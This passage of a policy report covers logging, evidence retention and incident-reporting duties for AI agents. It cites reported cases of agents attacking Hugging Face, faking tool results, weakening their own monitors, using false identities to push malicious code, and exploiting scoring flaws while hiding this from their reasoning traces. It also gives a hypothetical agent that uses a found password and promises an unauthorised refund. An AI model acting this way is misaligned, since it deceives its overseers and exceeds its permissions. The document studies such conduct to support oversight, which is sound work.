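Several agents can each pass every test on their own and still cause harm as a group. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) gives the example of German fuel stations, where pricing algorithms began to react to one another and prices rose although nobody had arranged it. It also cites the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to each other and nearly a trillion dollars of market value disappeared within minutes. Neither example involved large language models, but the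 paper also cites simulations in which language models sharing a fishery or a pasture used it up faster.

If a fuel company checked its own pricing algorithm, it would find the algorithm setting prices as instructed, and its behaviour might look normal. The anomaly exists only in the market as a whole, which has no single operator. Fernández Ashman and colleagues therefore criticised the European Commission's draft guidelines on serious incidents, as they stood in January 2026, for assuming that one system causes one event. They want the guidelines to cover interactions between systems and cumulative harm.

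Their criticism is sound, but the remedy is easier to write for one company than for a market. OpenAI held the messages of all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it could have set a baseline for the whole group. Thousands of edits to an open wiki by agents that pass one another answers are anomalous, even though a single edit is ordinary. When the agents belong to different companies, each company sees only its own agents' activity. A duty on individual companies would then miss the event unless someone else, such as a market regulator or a researcher, could combine the records.

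### Why most alarms would be false

Companies run far too many agents for people to read every trajectory, so a reporting duty would depend on automated detectors. Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour it is meant to detect is rare.

Anthropic's review found six problem runs among 141,006. At that rate, a detector that catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary runs would catch about five of the six problem runs and wrongly flag about 141 ordinary ones. Only about 3.7% of its flags, or one in 27, would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one ordinary run in 26,000.

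The same detector would look very accurate in a different setting. Eurasia Review reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs. The detector would catch nine of those 10 and probably raise no false alarms. But the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so its rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. A company could therefore publish a high accuracy figure from a test like this and still send a regulator mostly false alarms.

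If the law made every flag reportable, the regulator would receive about 146 reports for every five real cases at Anthropic's rate. A company with ten million runs would send more than 10,000 reports. A company could cut its reports by making its detector less sensitive. If the new setting caught only half the true cases and wrongly flagged one ordinary run in 10,000, the original 141,006 runs would produce 17 reports instead of 146. The company would look better behaved despite missing three of its six real incidents.

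The duty to disclose should therefore apply to events that someone has checked. If reviewers dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the true cases, they would be left with about five true cases and one or two false alarms. This assumes that the reviewers don't make the same mistakes as the detector, which is doubtful if both are versions of the same model. The federal practices recommend having people verify the key facts and models from a different family cross-check them. The company should keep dismissed flags in its log, because a later investigator may want to see them.

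Review does not help with cases the detector never flags. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* says that narrow detection rules miss new kinds of failure, while broad ones wear staff out with alerts about legitimate behaviour. The 90% in the example is also a high estimate for behaviour that nobody has seen before, since nobody can measure how well a detector finds it.

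### What should trigger a report

A severity trigger makes an event reportable once the seriousness of its consequences, or of the limits the agent broke, passes a set level. This keeps the number of reports down and puts the serious ones first. Which events are reported depends heavily on whether potential harm counts. In the UK tests, one agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm in any of the ten runs, so a trigger based on actual harm would have produced no report. Severity also has to include the number of people affected, or the trigger would miss cases like the GPT-4o update, where each conversation might look trivial.

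A novelty trigger would require a report the first time a company sees a type of behaviour. Regulators would get few reports and learn something from most of them. But each company knows only its own history, so it cannot tell whether an event is new to the industry. Worse, the duty would lapse as the behaviour became common. OpenAI's agents were using an improvised message board in May, so under this trigger the company might not have had to report the much larger one in July. Novelty seems more useful for deciding which reports a regulator reads first.

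A third trigger would apply when a company has not explained a behaviour within a set time, say 30 days. This comes closest to the idea of an anomaly, and it would give companies a reason to investigate. It would also produce some odd results. Under a 30-day limit, OpenAI would have had to report the goblin behaviour, which took months to explain, but not the sycophantic update, for which it published a tentative explanation eight days after the release began.

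Whether Anthropic would have met a 30-day limit for Claude depends on when the count starts. The first fault began on 5 August, and Anthropic announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes on 12 September, 38 days later. The company would have missed a limit counted from the first fault but easily met one counted from late August, when it opened its investigation. If the limit ran from the start of the investigation, a company could postpone its deadline by investigating later. The law should therefore count from the first credible complaint or alert, even though companies will argue about which complaints were credible.

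Severity is the best main trigger, provided that it takes into account near misses and the number of people affected. The time limit is a useful addition for less serious behaviour that still matters, such as an agent repeatedly getting into accounts it wasn't given access to. It should apply only above a minimum level of significance, so that regulators don't receive reports of trivial cases such as the goblins. A tentative explanation should not stop the time limit from running, since a company can nearly always think of one.

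## Which companies hold the evidence

A company can explain a model's behaviour by a deadline only if it can get the records, and usually no single company has all of them. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop identified this as a problem. Developers, resellers, cloud companies and other vendors may each control technical records that an investigator needs. If the law made only one of them responsible for reporting, its report could be nearly empty.

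### What each party can see

The developer has the training records and the history of each version of the model. It sees conversations only when customers use its own service or when a host passes the conversations on. The host runs the model, so every prompt and response goes through its machines, even if it stores none of them. The deployer sees what its software sends and receives. It also sets the agent's instructions and permissions, so it knows best what the agent was supposed to do.

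An outside evaluator's access to evidence depends on who runs the test. An evaluator that runs an agent on its own machines can record every command the agent gives there. METR became involved after the Hugging Face attack, so it relied on the trajectories OpenAI supplied.

When an agent accesses a system, the system's owner sees only what the agent did there. Hugging Face could reconstruct what the agents did in the July attack but, according to METR, misjudged their goals.

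One company can have several of these roles. Google develops and hosts Gemini, and OpenAI was both developer and operator in the tests that led to the attack. There may also be a company in between, such as a software firm that builds an agent and sells it to the wholesaler. The software firm may then be the one with the trajectory.

### What the main services keep

Customers can often reach the same model through several services, and the service they choose affects which company keeps the conversation. The table compares the default terms that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google Cloud offered in 2026 with those in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* and *Data retention*. It leaves out logs that customers keep themselves.

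| Service and model | What the company keeps | For how long | Can the model's developer read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own service | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Yes |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud | Samples that show signs of abuse | No period given | No |
| Most OpenAI models on Bedrock | Traffic that an automatic filter flags | Up to 30 days | No |
| Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | No |
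| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | Nothing | Not applicable | No |
| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | Prompts under investigation for abuse | Up to 90 days | Yes, as Google is the developer |
| Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Yes |

Microsoft's current terms give no time limit for data retention. In February 2025, a Microsoft employee gave the limit as 30 days (Singh, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*), but Microsoft revised the terms that October. Google has a separate service for software developers, with different rules. As of February 2026, the company kept all prompts, context and outputs from that service for 55 days, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*.

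Anthropic can't read what its models do on Bedrock because AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter (AWS, *Data protection*). On Google Cloud, customers who want to use Claude Fable 5 must agree to share their prompts and responses with Anthropic. An investigator would therefore have to ask AWS about the model's behaviour on Bedrock, but could ask Anthropic about the same behaviour on Google Cloud.

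These arrangements also change quickly. In June 2026, AWS's *Data retention* required customers of certain models to let AWS share their data with the developer. By November, AWS had stopped sharing the data and was reviewing it in-house. A law that assumed the June arrangement would have been out of date within five months. Legislation should therefore require some company to keep the record, regardless of the contract terms.

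The companies keep these logs mainly to catch customers who misuse a model, so the logs are less useful for investigating a model that misbehaves. Microsoft stores samples for human review when its system finds signs of abuse, and its reviewers can open only material that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern. If an agent sends a polite email that nobody authorised, the system may not flag it, and Microsoft would store no sample for its reviewers.

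Google's terms for most Gemini models mention logging prompts but not responses. This matters less for an agent than for a chatbot, because each new prompt to an agent usually repeats its earlier steps. The last prompt would contain most of the run, but not the agent's final action.

Deployers can keep a fuller log, but on Google's service, as on Bedrock, they have to turn logging on, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Google then copies certain requests and responses into a database the customer chooses.

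It is harder to establish whether anyone keeps the reasoning trace. AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud use these terms to explain how they handle prompts and outputs, but they don't mention reasoning traces, so customers cannot tell from the terms whether the host stores the trace with the answer. Users of OpenAI's Codex receive a readable summary and an encrypted block. A legal duty would need to name the trace expressly, because companies could otherwise reasonably disagree about whether it is part of the output.

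### What zero retention removes

Many customers have good privacy reasons for not wanting a developer or host to keep their data. When OpenAI approves a customer for zero data retention, it excludes the customer's prompts and responses from its abuse logs and turns off storage of responses. Zero retention does not affect the log of administrative events, such as changes to users and access keys, that OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* describes. An investigator could learn from that log that someone had created a new key, but not what an agent did with it.

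Several of OpenAI's features store data even for customers with zero data retention. Its service for running agents keeps their data until someone deletes it, but OpenAI deletes the files in its temporary work environments when those environments expire. If an agent uses another company's tool, that company decides how long to keep the data it receives.

After giving written notice, OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then keep content that its filters flag. This would help with a continuing problem, but OpenAI couldn't recover earlier conversations because it hadn't stored them.

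Microsoft offers approved customers a similar option, under which it stores no samples and no person reviews them. Automatic checks may continue, though Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. Google exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from abuse logging by default for most Gemini models. Large companies are more likely to have such agreements, so some of the heaviest users may leave the fewest records with Google.

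OpenAI makes customers with zero retention responsible for meeting any legal duty to report. This is reasonable as long as they keep their own log. A law could let a deployer stop the host from keeping a copy only if the deployer kept an equivalent one. The companies are already moving towards something similar. OpenAI has a version of zero retention in which it runs automatic safety checks while the customer controls the storage. AWS exempts some customers from the 30-day rule for Claude Fable until the end of 2026, and plans to let them provide the storage and hold the encryption keys. An investigator would still need a legal right to see those files, since the customer might be the company under investigation.

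### An unauthorised message

In another hypothetical case, the wholesaler's agent runs on Claude Fable 5 through Bedrock. A clerk asks it to get a late order onto Friday's van, which is full. The agent emails a restaurant whose order is on the van and promises a refund if the restaurant waits until Monday. Nobody at the wholesaler approved the refund or the email. The restaurant waits, receives no refund, and complains 45 days later.

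| Evidence | Who has it on day 45 |
|---|---|
| The clerk's request and the agent's instructions and permissions | The wholesaler, if its software saved them |
| Everything that went into and out of the model | The wholesaler, if it turned on Bedrock's log; AWS's own copy has expired |
| The email | The restaurant, and probably the wholesaler's email system |
| The account that used the model, and when | AWS |
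| The data that other companies' tools received | Each of those companies, if it kept the data |
| The model's training records | Anthropic |
| How often the model does this across all its customers | Nobody |

No company has a combined record of the conversations, which might be the most useful record for preventing another case. OpenAI could explain the goblins only because it could compare a great many conversations. In this case, each deployer has its own conversations, AWS has the last 30 days from Bedrock, and Anthropic has those from its own service and from Google Cloud. Unless somebody combines them, each company might see one odd email and reasonably treat it as a fluke.

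The restaurant knows about the broken promise, but it may not know that an AI model wrote the email, and it has probably never heard of Bedrock. It can complain only to the wholesaler. The law should therefore require the wholesaler to keep the trajectory and to ask AWS and Anthropic for the evidence they hold, and it should require those two companies to respond.

Thirty days of retention is also too short, since the Medicare and DseWiki incidents each took more than 80 days to become public. If either had involved ordinary customer traffic on Bedrock, AWS's copy would have expired by then. OpenAI's terms already allow longer retention where the law requires it, so a statute could extend the period without changing the contract.

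Participants in the NIST workshop wanted contracts to include audit rights, notice of incidents and commitments to supply evidence. A government department might get AWS to agree to these terms, but a grocery wholesaler will almost certainly have to accept its standard ones. This is a strong reason to put at least the duty to preserve evidence into law. According to MeriTalk, the participants also wanted clear responsibilities across vendors, which separate contracts may not provide.

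### Cloud companies as record keepers

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies should act as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators. Cloud companies would help protect models from theft, record who used their computers and how much, and check that customers' activities matched what they had declared. In some cases they would also cut off customers who broke the rules.

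The proposal borrows from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to verify who their customers are. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had proposed a similar scheme in 2023 for customers who rent very large amounts of computing power. A few cloud companies serve many AI developers, so a regulator could deal with fewer firms than if it regulated the developers directly. The cloud companies already collect names, payment details, internet addresses and hours of use, mostly for billing and security.

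Such records would be most useful for finding out who was responsible for an incident. Lütje could trace almost all the DseWiki revisions to addresses registered to Microsoft, but no further. Microsoft would normally know which customer account was using those addresses. If it had been required to keep that information and give it to a regulator on request, the moderator might have had an answer in June.

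The United States began to build a more limited version. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required cloud companies to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. In early 2024 the department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of every foreign customer. A telecommunications advisory committee had criticised the broad identity checks as ineffective against cyber threats, risky for privacy and bad for American cloud companies' business. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalised its proposal.

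Even if the American rules had survived, they would have done little to help investigate anomalous behaviour. They dealt with the size of a training run, not how the model behaved afterwards. Cloud companies would have reported only on foreign customers, and American developers would have reported on themselves.

The main objection to the larger proposal is that a host can see how much computing a customer uses but not what it is used for. Heim and colleagues accept this for companies that rent out computers, which can measure power use, network traffic and how busy the chips are but normally can't inspect the customer's code or data. A host can probably use these readings to distinguish the training of a large model from ordinary use. It could not tell whether an agent booked a van with a stolen password, because the booking uses about the same amount of computing either way.

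Even the broader classifications are uncertain. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, a classifier identified with 95% accuracy which of ten types of AI model was running. But researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, under tidier conditions than in a real data centre. Heim and colleagues also warn that a 5% error rate may be too high when each mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer. A customer could also disguise a large training run or split it between several hosts.

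The objection is much weaker for services such as Bedrock, where the host runs the model and the text goes through its machines. Heim and colleagues leave these services out of their main proposal, although they say the same roles could help there. AWS already filters some of this traffic and stores some, so what it can investigate depends largely on its contracts and privacy commitments.

Heim and colleagues also discuss "confidential computing", in which special hardware lets a customer prove a fact about a job without revealing its code or data. This might eventually let a developer prove that it had run a particular safety test, but it seems less suitable for anomalies because the parties have to decide beforehand what to prove.

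Cloud companies are not always neutral. Google hosts its own models, and other large hosts have close partnerships with the developers they would be checking. Heim and colleagues would also apply the rules to a company's internal use of its own computers, which closes a loophole but leaves the company keeping records on itself. Hosts are well placed to identify customers and preserve evidence, but a regulator shouldn't rely on them to notice that a model has behaved strangely.

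### Which companies a rule should cover

Teichmann (2026) argues in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that legal duties should depend on who controls a system, who can foresee the harm, who benefits and who can act. These principles suggest different duties for developers and deployers, but a legislature still needs measurable criteria.

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, works fairly well as a threshold for developers. A developer knows the figure before release, and the EU already imposes heavier duties above 10^25 calculations. A compute threshold also covers models without customers. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on OpenAI's internal research model, which a threshold based on users or sales would not have covered. But a compute threshold needs regular revision, since better methods let developers train equally capable models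 with fewer calculations.

The number of users is a better guide to how much damage a widespread fault could do, such as the one in the GPT-4o update. Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply. Neither is a good measure of how dangerous a particular agent is. A revenue threshold for deployers could cover a supermarket chain whose chatbot only gives opening hours, and exempt a small firm whose agent can make payments.

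A rule based only on a company's role would instead cover too many companies. If every deployer had to keep full trajectories, the duty would apply to any shop that used an AI model to draft its emails. Heim and colleagues suggest better measures for deployed systems, including a system's access to the outside world and how far it can act without close supervision. By these measures, the duty would cover the wholesaler's agent, because it can send email and change bookings by itself, but not an agent that drafts messages for a clerk to check and send.

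This seems the best test for deployers, but it should count what an agent can reach as well as what the deployer meant to allow. The permissions that the wholesaler gave its agent did not include the carrier employee's password. Hosts of any size that offer models to other businesses should at least have to preserve evidence on request, because their customers may have nobody else to ask for it.

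### Openly released models

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. The developer then has no log of what the model does on other people's computers and cannot start one later. Teichmann explains that EU law relaxes some duties for open models because the developer has given up control, and that more of the burden moves to whoever deploys them. This is sensible for logs, since the developer has no way to record what happens on those computers.

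A host may still have some evidence. If a deployer rents computers to run an open model, the host can identify the customer and measure how much computing it used. If the host runs the model as a service, it could also keep the text, but it may not. For example, AWS's rule of storing flagged traffic for 30 days doesn't cover four of OpenAI's openly released models. If the deployer uses its own computers, it may be the only party with any record.

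Many deployers also fine-tune an open model, which means training it further on their own data. Strange behaviour could then come from the original training, the fine-tuning or both, so the deployer would need to keep its own training records. Teichmann notes that EU law is unclear about how much a company must change a model before taking on the full duties of a developer.

Open release gives investigators one advantage, which is that they can download the model's weights and test them. METR couldn't do that with OpenAI's internal model. Tests on a downloaded model could show that it sometimes uses passwords it finds, even if no log survives from the case that prompted the investigation. They could not show whether it did so on a particular day, or whose password it used.

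## What a useful log contains

An investigator reading an agent's log would want to learn what happened, which system did it, what instructions and access that system had, why it acted, and whether the same thing could happen again. An ordinary security log covers little of this. The carrier's log, for instance, would not show what the agent had read just before it logged in.

### The fields an investigator needs

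An investigator needs the full trajectory, with an exact time for every action. METR had to estimate most of the times in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI's trajectories didn't include them. The record should also cover the software around the model. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because its software doesn't pass on all the error messages. Anyone who read only the model's inputs and outputs might conclude the model was careless. To find the fault, an investigator would have to compare what the terminal printed with what the model received. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend storing the inputs and outputs of every component, labelled with the time, the session and the component.

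The trajectory should include actions that failed. Suppose the wholesaler's agent tried four passwords on the carrier's website before a fifth worked. A log of completed actions would show only the successful login, which might look like an accident. The four rejected attempts would show that the agent kept trying to get in. In their October 2026 guidance, NIST, the NSA and CISA ask companies to preserve rejected actions and tool calls as far as an investigation requires, according to the National Law Review.

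The investigator needs the exact version of the model and of the surrounding software to establish which system acted. The model's name isn't enough, because the provider can change the model without changing the name. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) calls for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between a behaviour and the model version, settings and stored documents that produced it. The paper describes this as a missing capability. A host could perhaps provide it by attaching to each response a signed fingerprint of the weights and settings that produced the response.

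One model may run thousands of agents, so the log should also identify the agent and the authority it was acting under. Saul (2026), who heads AWS's incident response team for customers, advised companies to do some of this work before anything goes wrong. His slides for NIST's May workshop, *Incident response preparation AI systems*, recommend cataloguing the service accounts, access keys and delegation tokens (credentials that let one program act on another's behalf) that a company's AI systems use. On DseWiki, agents used 3,103 names for what were probably fewer than 1,400 runs. A fixed identifier for each run would have let OpenAI, though not outsiders, easily match the names to runs.

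An agent's instructions include the web pages, emails and database entries it reads, as well as the system message and the user's request. Some agents also save notes for later runs. *Defending AI Systems*, from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), lists changes to an agent's memory among the records to capture. Without these records, an investigator could easily miss the cause of an incident. If an agent saves a mistaken note on Monday and acts on it on Thursday, Thursday's conversation will contain the note but not whatever led the agent to write it.

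To find out what the agent could reach, an investigator needs its permissions and a record of how it got access to each tool. Ezell and colleagues point out that the user or developer may have supplied the login, or the agent may have created its own account. They also want companies to record the state of a tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before and after the agent used it. For the carrier, that would mean recording the booking before and after the change.

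A useful log includes network records because they show which connections the agent actually made. Permissions show only what the company intended, which can be very different. OpenAI meant to keep its ExploitGym agents off the internet, so a list of their permissions would have misled an investigator about whether they could reach it.

The log should also record staff decisions and any changes staff make to an agent's instructions, permissions and safeguards. With a record of who changed Grok's standing instructions and when, an outsider could have quickly checked xAI's claim that such a change caused Grok's remarks about South Africa. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff looked into an alert about the agents' message board and advised that the run didn't need to stop. A log entry describing the alert, who saw it and the reasons for their advice would have helped the next team understand what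 it was seeing.

### How three lists of evidence compare

Ezell and colleagues advise companies on what to keep and report, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators on what to collect. The three federal agencies mainly address companies that train or test agents. The table compares their lists. Its federal column is based on the National Law Review's summary.

| Evidence | Ezell and colleagues | Dehghantanha and Homayoun | Federal practices |
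|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Yes, in every report | Yes, with proof | Weights and checkpoints, after an incident |
| Standing instructions | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Sampling settings | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Tool calls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning trace | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| Blocked actions | Attempted actions and filter results | Logs of policy checks | Yes |
| Documents the agent retrieved | Yes | Yes, as dated copies | The agent's environment, after an incident |
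| How the agent got access | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| Network records | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| Changes to training and software | Yes | Yes | Not named |

The gaps in the federal column are smaller than they look, because the agencies ask for logs sufficient to reconstruct an agent's trajectory, which nobody could do properly without its instructions. A compulsory rule should still name the fields, since a company that wanted to keep less could argue about what "sufficient" means. The missing record of access is more serious, because an agent that acts through someone else's account may leave nothing unusual in its list of tool calls except the account it used.

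Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds of evidence by how quickly each disappears, and this order is the most useful part of their list. The working memory of the chips that run the model disappears first, and may be overwritten between requests. The full prompt as the model received it, network traffic in transit, and the server's memory go next. Logs, document stores and the agent's own saved notes last longer, and model weights and training records last longest.

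Only someone who arranged beforehand to capture the shortest-lived evidence will have it. The most durable evidence usually stays with the developer, where the people harmed by the incident can't get it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give an invented example in which a financial firm's assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer has the training data and traces the behaviour to poisoned examples. The firm has the logs and documents and can show that a suspicious document doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself. The regulator has only the assistant's outputs, so it can't tell whether the fault lies in the model or in what the model read, and it later learns that the developer has updated the model.

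An invented case can't show how often this happens, and the two researchers say that nobody has tested their procedure on a body of real investigations. But their ranking matters for a legal duty, because a company must record prompts and tool calls as they happen and can't recover them afterwards. For weights and training records, a duty not to delete them would mostly be enough.

### Why a rerun may give a different result

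Even with all these fields, an investigator who reruns the agent on the same inputs will often fail to reproduce its mistake.

A model can respond differently to the same prompt, partly because the software deliberately adds randomness. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the serving software normally picks one at random, with likelier tokens picked more often. The "temperature" setting controls how strongly the software favours the likelier tokens, and a number called the seed fixes the sequence of random picks. If the log contains both, an investigator can in principle remove this source of variation.

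Answers can still differ at a temperature of zero, when the software always takes the most probable token. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so the order of addition affects the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant figures and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

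A host processes several customers' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of these additions. A customer's answer may therefore depend slightly on how busy the server was. Usually this makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher. The model then continues from different text, and the answers diverge.

Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They asked an openly released model, Qwen3-235B, to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size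 no longer affected the order, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate test on a smaller model, the rewritten software took 42 seconds to do what the standard version did in 26.

Small differences matter more for an agent, because each action affects what it sees next. If each of 200 steps had a 1% chance of going differently, a rerun would have about a 13% chance of following the original course to the end. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list changes to the agent's surroundings, changes to the model itself, and hidden routing among the causes of such differences. In hidden routing, the provider sends some requests to a different model or server. Misdirected requests caused one of Anthropic's faults in August 2025, so a host should log which group of servers handled each request.

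If a log saves the agent's original output, investigators don't have to regenerate what the agent did, and can use reruns to find out how often it would do the same thing again. A law could instead require hosts to make model runs always repeatable, but that would take far more resources than saving the output and would slow down every customer's work for the sake of a few investigations.

For the wholesaler, this would mean restoring the agent to the moment when the carrier's website refused the change and running it 100 times with a copy of the mailbox and an imitation of the website. If the agent used the stranger's password in 30 runs, the company would have a serious fault to fix. If it never did, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is a lot for an agent that arranges thousands of deliveries.

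Replaying the saved trajectory avoids the problem of varying results because it tests the controls on the original record, whether or not the model would produce it again. The federal agencies suggest doing this before restarting an agent, to check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, according to the National Law Review.

### What the reasoning trace leaves out

ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop wanted companies to capture what they called "reasoning-layer telemetry". An agent's reasoning trace is the most obvious record of this kind, but it can leave out whatever most influenced the model.

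*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) measured how often a model's reasoning trace omits something that influenced its answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where exploiting a flaw in the scoring earned rewards. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of their traces.

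Both named models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The results from multiple-choice questions are also a poor guide to long agent runs, because a model can pick an answer without writing down much of its working, while an agent that has to plan fifty tool calls probably needs to write out more of the plan. The study still supports treating a trace that mentions an intention to cheat as good evidence, and an innocent trace as weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

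In the wholesaler's case, the trace might record that the clerk needs the delivery by Friday and that the login in the old email should work. This would show that the agent had noticed the password and chosen to use it, but not why. Ezell and colleagues offer a way to narrow down the reason by dividing an agent's errors into failures to notice something, understand it, choose well, and carry out the choice. If the email said "do not share this password", the agent might have overlooked the warning, misread it, or understood it and gone ahead. They stress that these categories describe visible behaviour and don't imply a humanlike mind.

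The investigator can test each possibility by changing one thing and running the agent many times. If the agent stops using the password when the warning appears at the top of the email, it probably overlooked the warning before. If it continues, the developer may need to examine how it trained the model. The reasoning trace is most useful here as a source of ideas to test.

### How a hash chain exposes tampering

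A company may want to change a log that embarrasses it, and an agent may be able to change one. The executive who wrote in TechRadar notes that agents have weakened their own monitors. So the federal agencies want logs that resist tampering and that agents can't reach. A hash chain is a common way to make tampering detectable.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short code, called a hash. The same data always produces the same hash, and even a tiny change produces a different one. In a chain, the software calculates each new hash from the latest entry and the previous hash, so every hash depends on all the entries before it.

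In a toy version, the hash starts at zero. For each entry, the software multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds a number that stands for the entry, and keeps the last three digits. The last column shows what happens if someone later alters the fourth entry, changing its number from 81 to 80.

| Entry | Number | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent looks up the delivery | 12 | 012 | 012 |
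| Carrier's website refuses the change | 45 | 417 | 417 |
| Agent opens the old email | 30 | 957 | 957 |
| Agent logs in with the password | 81 | 748 | 747 |
| Agent moves the delivery | 27 | 215 | 184 |

The alteration changes the fourth hash and every hash after it. If someone deleted the fourth entry instead, the chain would end in 694. A forger could easily defeat the toy version by searching for another set of numbers that also ends in 215. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 have so many possible results that this search is infeasible.

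The chain alone doesn't protect against a company that rewrites the log, because the company can recalculate every hash from the altered entry onwards. The company therefore has to send the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. A regulator might receive one every hour, which would reveal nothing about the log's contents. If the regulator later obtained the log, it could recalculate the chain and compare the results with the hashes it had received. The company could still alter entries made since the last hash it sent, so shorter intervals leave less room for tampering.

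METR could not rule out that agents had altered their message board before OpenAI copied it. If OpenAI had chained the messages as they arrived and stored the hashes where the agents couldn't reach them, METR could have checked whether anyone had altered earlier messages. A hash of the copy made on 20 July could show only that nobody had changed the copy after that date.

A hash chain can't show that an event was never logged. If the wholesaler's software never recorded the login, the chain would run from the old email to the changed booking without any sign of a gap. A hash chain also can't show whether an entry is true. It would have preserved the tool results that OpenAI's agents faked. The software that runs a tool should therefore log the tool's result, so that the log doesn't depend on the model's text.

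To find missing entries, an investigator has to compare the log with records that someone else keeps. The carrier has its own record of the login, and the host may have a count of the model calls it billed for. If the host billed for seven calls and the wholesaler's log contains six, the wholesaler needs to explain the difference.

### What a company can afford to keep

Text takes up little space. If a host processes a trillion tokens a day and stores each one as a four-byte number, it will accumulate 4 terabytes (TB) a day, or about 730 TB over six months. At an illustrative price of $20 per TB per month, storing all of that would cost about $14,600 a month. Timestamps, labels and backup copies would add to this, and screenshots from agents that browse the web could add much more.

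Storing the model's internal activations would take far more space than storing the text. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model calculates between input and output, and researchers study them for signs of what influenced a response. In a model with 80 layers, saving 8,192 two-byte numbers from each layer takes about 1.3 megabytes per token. At a trillion tokens a day, that is about 1.3 exabytes (1.3 million TB), more than 300,000 times as much as the text. At the same price per terabyte, storing a single day's activations would cost $26 million a month.

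A developer that keeps the weights and the exact tokens can usually recalculate the activations later. Rounding may make the numbers slightly different, but the saved text fixes every token, so these differences can't change the text as they can in an ordinary rerun. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up only 2 TB, so keeping the weights of every version that customers have used is one of the cheapest and most useful things a developer can do. This is harder during training, when the weights change constantly and the developer would have to choose which checkpoints to keep.

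Published figures suggest that a trillion tokens a day is low for the largest companies. In October 2025, Google said it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across its products, or about 43 trillion a day. Storing that text would take about 173 TB a day, or 32,000 TB over six months, and six months of it would cost about $630,000 a month to keep. OpenAI said the same month that customers of its programming interface were using 6 billion tokens a minute, which is about 8.6 trillion a day, or 6,300 TB over six months. Both companies' volumes have probably grown since then, but even at ten times Google's figure, the raw text would cost about $6.3 million a month to store, which a company of that size can afford.

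A log may also need less storage than one would estimate from total token counts, because an agent's software resends the earlier conversation with every call. If a run makes 100 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens, the model receives about 5 million tokens in total, of which only 100,000 are new. Storing only the new tokens takes about 2% of the space and loses no information.

A company could afford to keep the text of every run, along with its instructions, permissions, settings, version numbers and reasoning trace, though privacy law may require it to keep less. Activations, full copies of the agent's environment and complete captures of network traffic are too bulky to keep for every run, so the company should save them only after a trigger, such as an alert, a complaint or a near miss. The trigger should also stop any scheduled deletion of the run's other records.

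An investigation may start long after the incident. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the false tip that its model had sent to the Philadelphia police, and Google took about four months to confirm its Gemini case, according to TechRadar. Keeping the text for six months would have covered both cases. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that companies extend for an investigation or for riskier uses, such as agents that help with financial decisions, make purchases through users' accounts or read material about weapons.

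### Federal logging rules and the draft standards

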